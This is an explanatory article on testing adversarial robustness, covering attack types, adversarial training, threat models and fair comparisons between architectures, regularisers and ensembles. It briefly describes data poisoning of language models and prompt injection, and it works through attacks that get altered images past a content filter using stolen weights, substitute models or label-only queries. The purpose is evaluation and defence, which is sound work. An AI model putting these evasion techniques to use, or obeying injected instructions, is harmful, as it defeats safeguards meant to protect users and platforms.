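# Testing whether architecture, regularisation and ensembling protect AI models against attack

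## Attacks, design choices and what a test of a defence can show

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs while someone is trying to make it fail. The best-studied failure is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences. Many of these are decisions about how to build or train the model itself, such as changing the architecture, adding a regulariser or using several models in place of one. Testing whether such a decision protects a model is harder than testing whether it makes the model more accurate, and a little mathematics shows why.

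### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goal. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised language models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Membership inference is a privacy attack, in which the attacker queries a model to learn whether a particular record was in its training data. In prompt injection, the attacker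 plants instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them.

Evasion attacks are usually tested on images, because a single number, the perturbation budget ε, can limit the attacker's changes. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to ε. Colour values have 256 levels, and the usual budget for small images is 8/255, or eight levels up or down. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers do not follow such a rule, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

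### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a given attack. Neither measure means much without the other. For example, no attack can change the output of a classifier that always answers "frog", but on ten equally common classes its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares accuracy on clean images with accuracy under attack for 186 models hardened by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model got 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. The 98 hardened models at the 8/255 budget averaged 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack.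 Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of undefended models with the same or a closely related architecture.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Whether it equals 100% minus robust accuracy depends on which attempts one counts. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a model with 64.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in a hundred classes. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 47.9%, which they describe as a success rate of 52%. That figure includes images the model misclassified even without the attack. The attack changed the result for only about a quarter of the images the model had classified correctly.

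With language models, there is often no correct label to check a reply against. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists outcomes that may count as a successful attack, such as leaking information, obeying an injected instruction or misusing a tool. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether a reply counts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that the judges did no better than chance on average. Some reported gains in attack strength therefore came from the judges' mistakes.

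### Why people expect a design choice to help

Architecture means the kinds of layer in a model, their arrangement and their size. Regularisation means any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random units during training). Ensembling means combining the predictions of several models. The number of possible combinations of design choices grows quickly. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 240 combinations of starting model, loss function and fine-tuning method, even though it looked only at adapting pretrained image models.

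The hope that architecture, regularisation and ensembling might protect a model goes back to early guesses about what causes adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) lists the explanations of the time, which were that deep networks were too nonlinear and perhaps had too little regularisation and too little averaging over models. Each explanation suggests a defence. If a network computes too jagged a function, a different architecture might compute a smoother one. If the network has overfitted, regularisation might help. If every model has its own quirks, they should cancel out when many models are averaged.

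The tests of these defences mostly used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a large perturbation budget of 0.25. Dropout and other generic regularisers gave no significant protection. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. Changing the architecture helped more. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that resisted attack did not train well.

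### A case with an exact answer

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, rather than because they are too nonlinear, as researchers first suspected. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the best possible attack.

Take a classifier with 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, no entry of which may exceed ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, and the score moves by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as $w_i$, so

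$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \;\approx\; 0.0314\times 30.72 \;\approx\; 0.96.$$

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. No cleverer attack exists. (The sum ignores the fact that a colour value cannot go below 0 or above 1, which costs the attacker a little on very dark or very bright pixels.)

Now let chance pick the signs. Every entry of $\delta$ is still +ε or −ε, but a coin decides which. The terms mostly cancel, the average shift is zero, and the typical shift is the standard deviation

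$$\varepsilon\|w\|_2 \;\approx\; 0.0314\times 0.01\times\sqrt{3072} \;\approx\; 0.017.$$

The two changes are equally large at every pixel, but one moves the score 55 times as far as the other. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, so it grows with image size.

Suppose this classifier has a clean accuracy of 100% on the test images, with every score between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero. To flip the most marginal image, random noise would have to shift its score by almost six standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens in fewer than one noisy copy in ten million. An ordinary test would therefore also show 100% accuracy under noise. Robust accuracy is zero, because an attacker can move every score by 0.96.

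Real data behave much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the sign attack raised that rate to 99% at a budget of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the general point with a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a good score under random noise shows that the system rarely fails by chance but says very little about how well it resists attack.

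### Adversarial training

If the trouble lies in the worst allowed input, one remedy is to train on the worst allowed input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

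Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $(x,y)$ is an input with its label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change.

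For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. With labels $y=\pm1$, the worst change reduces the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training amounts to requiring a margin bigger than that. A deep network has no such formula, and the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any that have left the budget back inside it, and repeats. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual ten steps make each training iteration take nine times as much computation as a normal one.

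The protection comes from training on perturbations chosen to maximise the loss. In the 2014 experiments, training against a one-step version of the attack, which is weak by later standards, cut the error rate on that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

Adversarial training is the benchmark for any other design choice proposed as a defence. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 using 300 million synthetic training images, and they extrapolate that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. This is partly because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In a small study with human viewers, they estimated that this was true of about a tenth of the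 images, so a model scoring 100% would have to agree with labels that people reject.

### A failed attack has two explanations

Defences are hard to test because PGD and similar attacks search for the worst allowed change to an input but are not guaranteed to find it.

Call the true robust accuracy of a model $R(f)$: the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every allowed change. An attack $a$ tries only some of those changes, and the share of inputs that survive it is $R_a(f)$. The attack can succeed only where a harmful change exists, so

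$$R(f)\;\le\;R_a(f)\quad\text{for every attack } a \text{ that keeps to the budget.}$$

Every measured robust accuracy is thus an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It defines robustness as one minus the worst risk over all admissible attacks, and nobody can run all of them.

Clean accuracy measured on a thousand images may be off by a point or two in either direction, and testing more images will fix that. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that the error from a weak attack always favours the defender. Only a better attack removes this error, however many images are tested, so *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) insists on attackers who adapt to the defence and have no artificial cap on their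 computing budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that results depend on the attack budget, since a single successful attempt is enough to beat a defence.

The error in the first figure can be small or very large, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Mądry and colleagues published their model and invited people to attack it. Two years later, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reported a stronger attack that lowered the model's robust accuracy by about two points, to 44.03%. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network. On CIFAR-10, the same model scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, 54.0% under a plain PGD attack with 500 steps, and 10.9% under the best attacks that they fitted to the defence, measured on 100 images. It therefore went from 16 points ahead of the Mądry model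 on the first figures to 33 points behind on the last.

So a comparison between two designs can come out backwards even when both face the same attack. Write $g_a(f)=R_a(f)-R(f)$ for the part of the score that the attack failed to remove. Then for designs $A$ and $B$

$$R_a(A)-R_a(B)\;=\;\big[R(A)-R(B)\big]+\big[g_a(A)-g_a(B)\big].$$

The developer wants to know the first bracket. The second measures how much better $A$ is at defeating this particular attack. A new architecture, regulariser or ensemble can easily change the second bracket, for example through gradient masking, where the gradients stop being useful to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

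Successful attacks are much easier to judge. An altered image that stays within the budget and fools the model proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, and anyone can check it. The check is necessary. An earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes of up to ten times the permitted size.

A failed attack produces no comparable evidence to check. Some models have proven lower limits on their robustness, but Vassilev and colleagues note that defences in this field mostly rest on experience rather than proof. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare evaluating a defence to proving a theorem, since both try to establish that something is impossible. They argue that evaluators should start by assuming the defence does not work. It may not be possible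 to determine whether a model has adversarial examples, so Uesato and colleagues pose a question that an evaluator can investigate, which is whether the attack would have found such examples if they existed.

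## Turning a threat model into a claim that can fail

A tester can refute a developer's claim that a model is robust only if the claim specifies the attacker. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss any adversarial examples the tester finds by replying that no real attacker would have the weights, so many attempts, or the freedom to change an image that much. A threat model settles these points before the test by specifying what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Each part fixes a setting of the test.

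### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's goal determines which outcomes count as success. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to get, and the attack code has to optimise a different objective in each case. The goal also determines the test inputs. Someone trying to get prohibited pictures past a filter gains nothing when the filter blocks a harmless picture, so only prohibited pictures belong in the test.

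An attacker's knowledge is what they have learned about the system, such as its architecture, its weights or the defence it uses, and it determines what the attack code may read. Their access is what they can do to the running system and what they see in return, which may be a score for every class, only the final label, or nothing. The two are easy to confuse, but an attacker can have either without the other. A former employee, for example, may know exactly how a filter works but have no way to query it.

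The tester expresses the permitted changes as a norm and a perturbation budget ε or, where no norm fits, as a list of allowed edits. The attack code counts queries to enforce the query limit, and the tester has to decide whether that limit applies to each input or to the whole attack. The tester states the computing budget as a number of attack steps, restarts and processor hours.

Besides the numbers that describe the attacker, the test needs a pass mark. A robust accuracy of 60% cannot confirm or refute the claim until someone has decided which figure would be too low.

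### What published frameworks and the law supply

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides terms for describing a threat model. For models that classify or predict, it sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, causing wrong outputs, and extracting private information. It lists six capabilities: control over the training data, the training labels, the test inputs, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. Attackers' knowledge ranges from black-box through gray-box to white-box, and a white-box attacker also knows about any defence. The taxonomy doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that results from different papers routinely can't be compared, because the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

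The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, and describes the techniques attackers use for them. Techniques also have a maturity label, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind their use. The labels range from "feasible", meaning that a technique has worked in research, to "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in a real incident. Collecting public models and datasets, which can help an attacker build a substitute for the target, is labelled "realized".

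ATLAS helps a tester decide which attackers to take seriously, but its entries describe techniques in words, so the tester still has to choose the norm, the query limit and the pass mark. The catalogue also changes quickly, so a threat model based on it should name the release. MITRE (2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 text, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, that includes measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or pass mark either. It does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to European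 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. Under the Act, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

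### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years. Security researchers have followed this principle ever since, and *The Attacker Moves Second* applies it to defences for language models. The paper sets no limit on the attacker's computing power because it tests whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Limited computing power protects a good cipher, since breaking it would take more than anyone has, but it doesn't protect a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

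The principle suits design choices well, because a regulariser or an ensemble is unlikely to stay secret for the life of the product. Companies publish their architectures, employees change jobs, and many developers start from a public model that an attacker can also download.

A test should include an attacker who has the model's weights, even if the developer expects to keep them secret. The weights are the nearest thing a trained model has to a key, so Kerckhoffs's principle could be read as allowing an attacker who knows the defence but not the weights. But weights make a poor key, because anyone who runs the model on their own device has a copy, and replacing them means retraining. Even retraining may not stop an attack, because adversarial examples built on one model often fool another trained for the same task.

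### Evidence about real attackers

Critics reply that attackers like this hardly exist. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied several thousand web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of the pages were adversarial examples made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

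Two other cases concern the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query count left out much of the real effort, which was people's time. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The response an attacker gets is delayed and reflects all the layers, so it is hard to learn much from any single attempt.

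*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could do to their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion. Over a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, although 8 of the 11 attack papers in the comparison needed that many. The paper concludes that research often assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice.

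The comparison of query numbers overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent. Together, these cases make up about 24% of the systems. Grosse and colleagues also caution that they looked only at public access and that real systems may be more exposed.

I think the evidence on past incidents is weaker than it looks for a different reason.

 

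Attackers choose the easiest method that works, as Apruzzese and colleagues stress. As long as cropping a logo gets a page past the detector, attackers have no reason to compute gradients, so their current behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do once a defence had stopped the simple tricks. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

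Assuming a weaker attacker is easier to justify when the system gives outsiders little information. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument for network intrusion detectors, which do not reveal their gradients and are not built to answer outsiders' queries. Hiding the gradients alone would achieve less, because an attacker without them could try random changes and keep the best one, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. That search needs feedback from a model, so refusing queries matters more than hiding gradients.

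A test can thus assume a weaker attacker when something enforces the weakness. For example, a server might return only "accepted" or "rejected" and close an account after 1,000 uploads. A tester can check those limits, although an attacker with ten accounts gets 10,000 uploads. Nothing guarantees that attackers will not find out about a defence. The attacker in the test may therefore lack access to weights, scores or queries, but should still know the defence and use the best attack available within those limits. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Their view is reasonable if the developer states the limit along with the result.

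### A filter for uploaded images

Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of ivory and uses a filter to block photographs of it. A seller wants to alter a photograph so that the filter accepts it and buyers still recognise the ivory. The seller knows how the filter works and may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The test set is 1,000 photographs of ivory that the filter blocks when they are unaltered.

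The pass mark depends on how many misses the marketplace can tolerate. If one kind of attacker uploads $n$ altered images a day, and moderators can find and remove $m$ that get through, the filter must block at least a share $1-m/n$. Suppose that moderators can handle ten a day from each kind of attacker. The marketplace expects 20 images a day from people with stolen weights, 50 from people who probe the filter with queries, and 100 from people who prepare an image on a substitute model and upload it once. This gives three claims:

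| What the attacker has | Norm and budget | Queries | Share that must stay blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's weights | ℓ∞, 8/255 | No limit | 50% |
| Only the answer "accepted" or "rejected" | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1,000 for each image, starting afresh | 80% |
| A substitute model | ℓ∞, 8/255 | None, and one upload | 90% |

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a positive score now means "block" and the test images' scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every score by 0.96, so the filter blocks none of the images and fails the first claim.

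An attacker with a substitute model changes each colour value in the direction that the substitute's weights suggest. If a share $p$ of those weights have the same sign as the filter's, the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1\,(2p-1)\;\approx\;0.96\,(2p-1).$$

With $p$ = 55% the fall is 0.096, which is not quite enough to get the lowest-scoring image through, so the filter blocks 100% and passes the third claim. But 48.1% of practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tune models from third parties. If the marketplace did the same and the attacker started from the same public model, $p$ might be 75%. The score would then fall by 0.48, and the filter would block only 52%. A result for this claim means little unless the tester reports which substitutes the attack used.

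The label-only attacker starts with one picture that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The attacker repeatedly tests the blend halfway between them and, after about 20 queries, finds a picture almost exactly on the boundary. Changing one colour value in that picture by half its range moves the score by 0.005, which is enough to determine the filter's answer, so each further query reveals the sign of one weight. The remaining queries reveal 980 signs, and changing those colour values by the full budget of 0.0314 lowers the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 980 ≈ 0.31. The filter blocks about 74% and fails the second claim. Attacks on deep networks also move along the boundary, and Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

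The words "starting afresh" in the table matter a lot because the weights are the same for every image. An attacker who combined the queries for four images could learn all 3,072 signs and get every image through. A tester who tries ten substitutes and counts an image as lost if any of them works has also broken the one-upload limit, by giving the attacker ten. To allow for sampling error on 1,000 images, the marketplace should look for at least 92% rather than 90%.

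A filter can also meet the first claim and fail the third. If 60% of the images withstand every allowed change but single uploads succeed for 15% of the images, the filter clears the first claim's 50% mark and misses the third's 90% mark. In real networks, the same setting can help against one attacker and hurt against another. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that a lower learning rate helped against attacks using substitute models, while a higher one helped against attacks using queries.

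### Changes that a small norm leaves out

A budget of 8/255 keeps the altered photograph almost identical to the original, but the ivory seller only needs buyers to recognise what is for sale. The seller can therefore crop the photograph, blur it, tilt it or put a hand in front of the carving. Even moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel, which no buyer would notice, can change many colour values by far more than 8/255.

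Known attacks on face recognition look much more like this. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in use.

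Norms fit other kinds of data even less well. An altered program still has to run and altered network traffic still has to reach its destination, but attacks borrowed from image research often produce examples that could not exist in practice. With text, changing a few characters can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Drawing a forbidden word in ASCII art greatly changes the input to a chatbot, though a person can still read the same word.

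Passing a small-norm test therefore doesn't show whether the marketplace's filter withstands cropping or blurring. The marketplace needs a fourth claim for those, with a list of allowed edits instead of a norm. The list might allow any crop that keeps 80% of the picture, any rotation of up to 30 degrees, and any blur through which nine out of ten people still recognise the ivory. The attacker might get 50 uploads, and the filter might have to block 80% of the images. This claim takes more work to test, because people have to check that each altered photograph would still sell the ivory.

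## Setting up a fair comparison between designs

Suppose the marketplace's filter passes all its tests and the developer credits a new architecture. The new filter may also be larger than the old one, or the developer may have trained it on more photographs and spent a month tuning it. Any of these rival explanations, called confounders, could account for the result. To rule them out, the tester needs a second filter that differs only in architecture, and has to attack both filters in the same way.

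### The baselines

A good test compares four models. Two have the design choice and two don't, and within each pair, one gets ordinary training and the other gets adversarial training.

The plain model with ordinary training is the undefended baseline. Comparing its clean accuracy with the modified model's shows how much the design choice reduces clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy helps check that the attack is strong enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so an attack that leaves such a network with 30% accuracy at that budget is too weak to test other designs.

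The plain model with adversarial training is a harder baseline to beat, and a more important one, because the developer could use it instead. A regulariser that raises robust accuracy from 0% to 20% is of little use if adversarial training alone reaches 50%, unless the regulariser takes much less compute. The fourth model combines the design choice with adversarial training, which shows whether the design choice improves robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves alone.

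### Size, data, computation and tuning

Larger networks tend to withstand attacks better after adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the best robust accuracy kept rising as they widened the network. Some early studies nevertheless compared a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, with a transformer more than three times its size. (A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others.) A tester can check whether size explains a lead by enlarging the smaller network and seeing whether the lead shrinks.

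Extra training data can improve robustness more than a new algorithm does. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-made labels, the best robust accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Pretraining also counts as extra data. If a design's advantage comes from extra data, the plain baseline catches up once it is trained on the same images.

Models of the same size can take different amounts of computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model with 79 million parameters using as much computation as the previous best CIFAR-10 model, which had 267 million. The smaller model scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a percentage point more than the larger one. A design that changes the computation needed for each training step, as an ensemble does, therefore needs two comparisons, one at equal size and one at equal computation. If the ranking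 differs between them, the test report should give both.

Tuning effort is the easiest confounder to overlook, because developers tend to spend more time on their own design than on the baseline. Suppose two designs are equally good, and the robust accuracy of each varies across training settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 settings will average 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of three only 1.7 points above it. A developer who tries 20 settings for the new design and three for the baseline will therefore see the new design lead by about 2 points on average, even though it is no better.

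Giving each design the same number of tuning trials and letting each keep its best settings is fairer than giving both identical settings, which may suit one design and not the other. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned each configuration separately for this reason. The tester should choose the settings by robust accuracy on images held back from the training set, and use the test images only once, at the end.

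### When training stops

Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks can get worse with longer training, whereas ordinary networks usually improve or at least get no worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and then fell to 48.6% by the end. Accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, so the network was overfitting.

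TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for each image and its attacked copy. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% looked like a large advance over plain adversarial training, but its code stopped training one epoch (one pass through the training data) after cutting the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues gave plain adversarial training the same architecture and the same 20-step PGD attack, and also allowed early stopping, it reached 57.7%.

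They also ran TRADES to the end of training, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. TRADES would lead by seven points if its best result were compared with plain training's final result. Plain training leads by 1.8 points when both are at their best, and TRADES leads by less than a point when both are at the end of training.

The study chose its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) by performance on the test images, which leaks information from the test into the choice of model. When 1,000 held-back training images were used instead, a smaller network's score barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.1%. The study also used a slightly stronger version of the PGD attack than the one used for TRADES, which lowered the plain model's score from 57.7% to 56.8%. This 0.9-point drop is half the gap between the two methods at their best, so a tester should run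 the same attack code on both models rather than copy a figure from an earlier paper.

Later researchers achieved much better results than early stopping had. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) reached 65.88%, 6.35 points above the previous best, with larger models, a different activation function, averaged weights and extra unlabelled images. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also suggests that synthetic data, the training loss and the number of parameters drove most of the progress. Size and data can make a model more robust, so a test of another design choice has to hold them fixed.

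### Minor settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used in 21 published versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size (how many images the network processes before each update) from 32 to 256. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. The papers seldom presented any of these settings as part of the method.

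They then varied the settings one at a time. For a large convolutional network, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy from 49.45% to 56.60% under a ten-step PGD attack, and from 46.43% to 52.19% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so a developer tuning for clean accuracy would not notice the gain. With a smaller network, replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Other settings mattered much less. Mild label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers, added half a point to a point.

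The results for TRADES show how easily such a setting can decide a comparison. These are AutoAttack scores for the same architecture at a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. It leads by 5.1 points if only TRADES gets the higher value, and trails by 1.3 if only plain training does. The original TRADES code used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, so a reader of the literature might have made a comparison close to the one in which TRADES trails. The table also qualifies the result on early stopping, because TRADES does seem to have a small advantage here, although it lowers clean accuracy by 2 points at the higher weight decay.

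Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other datasets. The best values probably don't, but the same sensitivity has appeared in other settings, including Zimmer and Karame's learning-rate tests.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

By 2021 several studies had concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared models of different sizes with different training. They chose DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

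With ordinary training, the transformer had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, compared with 17.8% for the other model. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. At a budget of 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to 0%.

After adversarial training, the transformer scored 35.50% and the convolutional network scored 26.41%. Bai and colleagues then changed only the convolutional network's activation function, replacing ReLU with GELU, the smooth curve that transformers normally use. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input and has a sharp corner at zero. With GELU, the convolutional network scored 35.51%, matching the transformer.

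The two models still had different training recipes, because neither worked well with the other's settings. The transformer lost 8.4 points under a 100-step PGD attack when it used the convolutional network's optimiser and lighter data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). The convolutional network's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. What the experiment isolated is also open to debate, because an activation function is arguably part of the architecture. The safest reading is that the nine points came from the activation function and not from the way transformers combine patches. GELU does not always help, however. In CIFAR-10 tests by Pang and colleagues, it lowered a small network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points.

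In a second experiment, the attacker could cover up to 10% of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the convolutional network 19.7%. The transformer had trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, so its training images already contained foreign patches. When the convolutional network trained with CutMix and one other form of augmentation, its accuracy reached 52.4%.

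Even in the matched comparison, the transformer still did better than the best-tuned convolutional network on unusual or corrupted images that no attacker had designed. For example, it scored 12.2% against 6.3% on a set of especially difficult photographs. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later revised that finding too, with a redesigned convolutional network that matched or beat a transformer of similar size.

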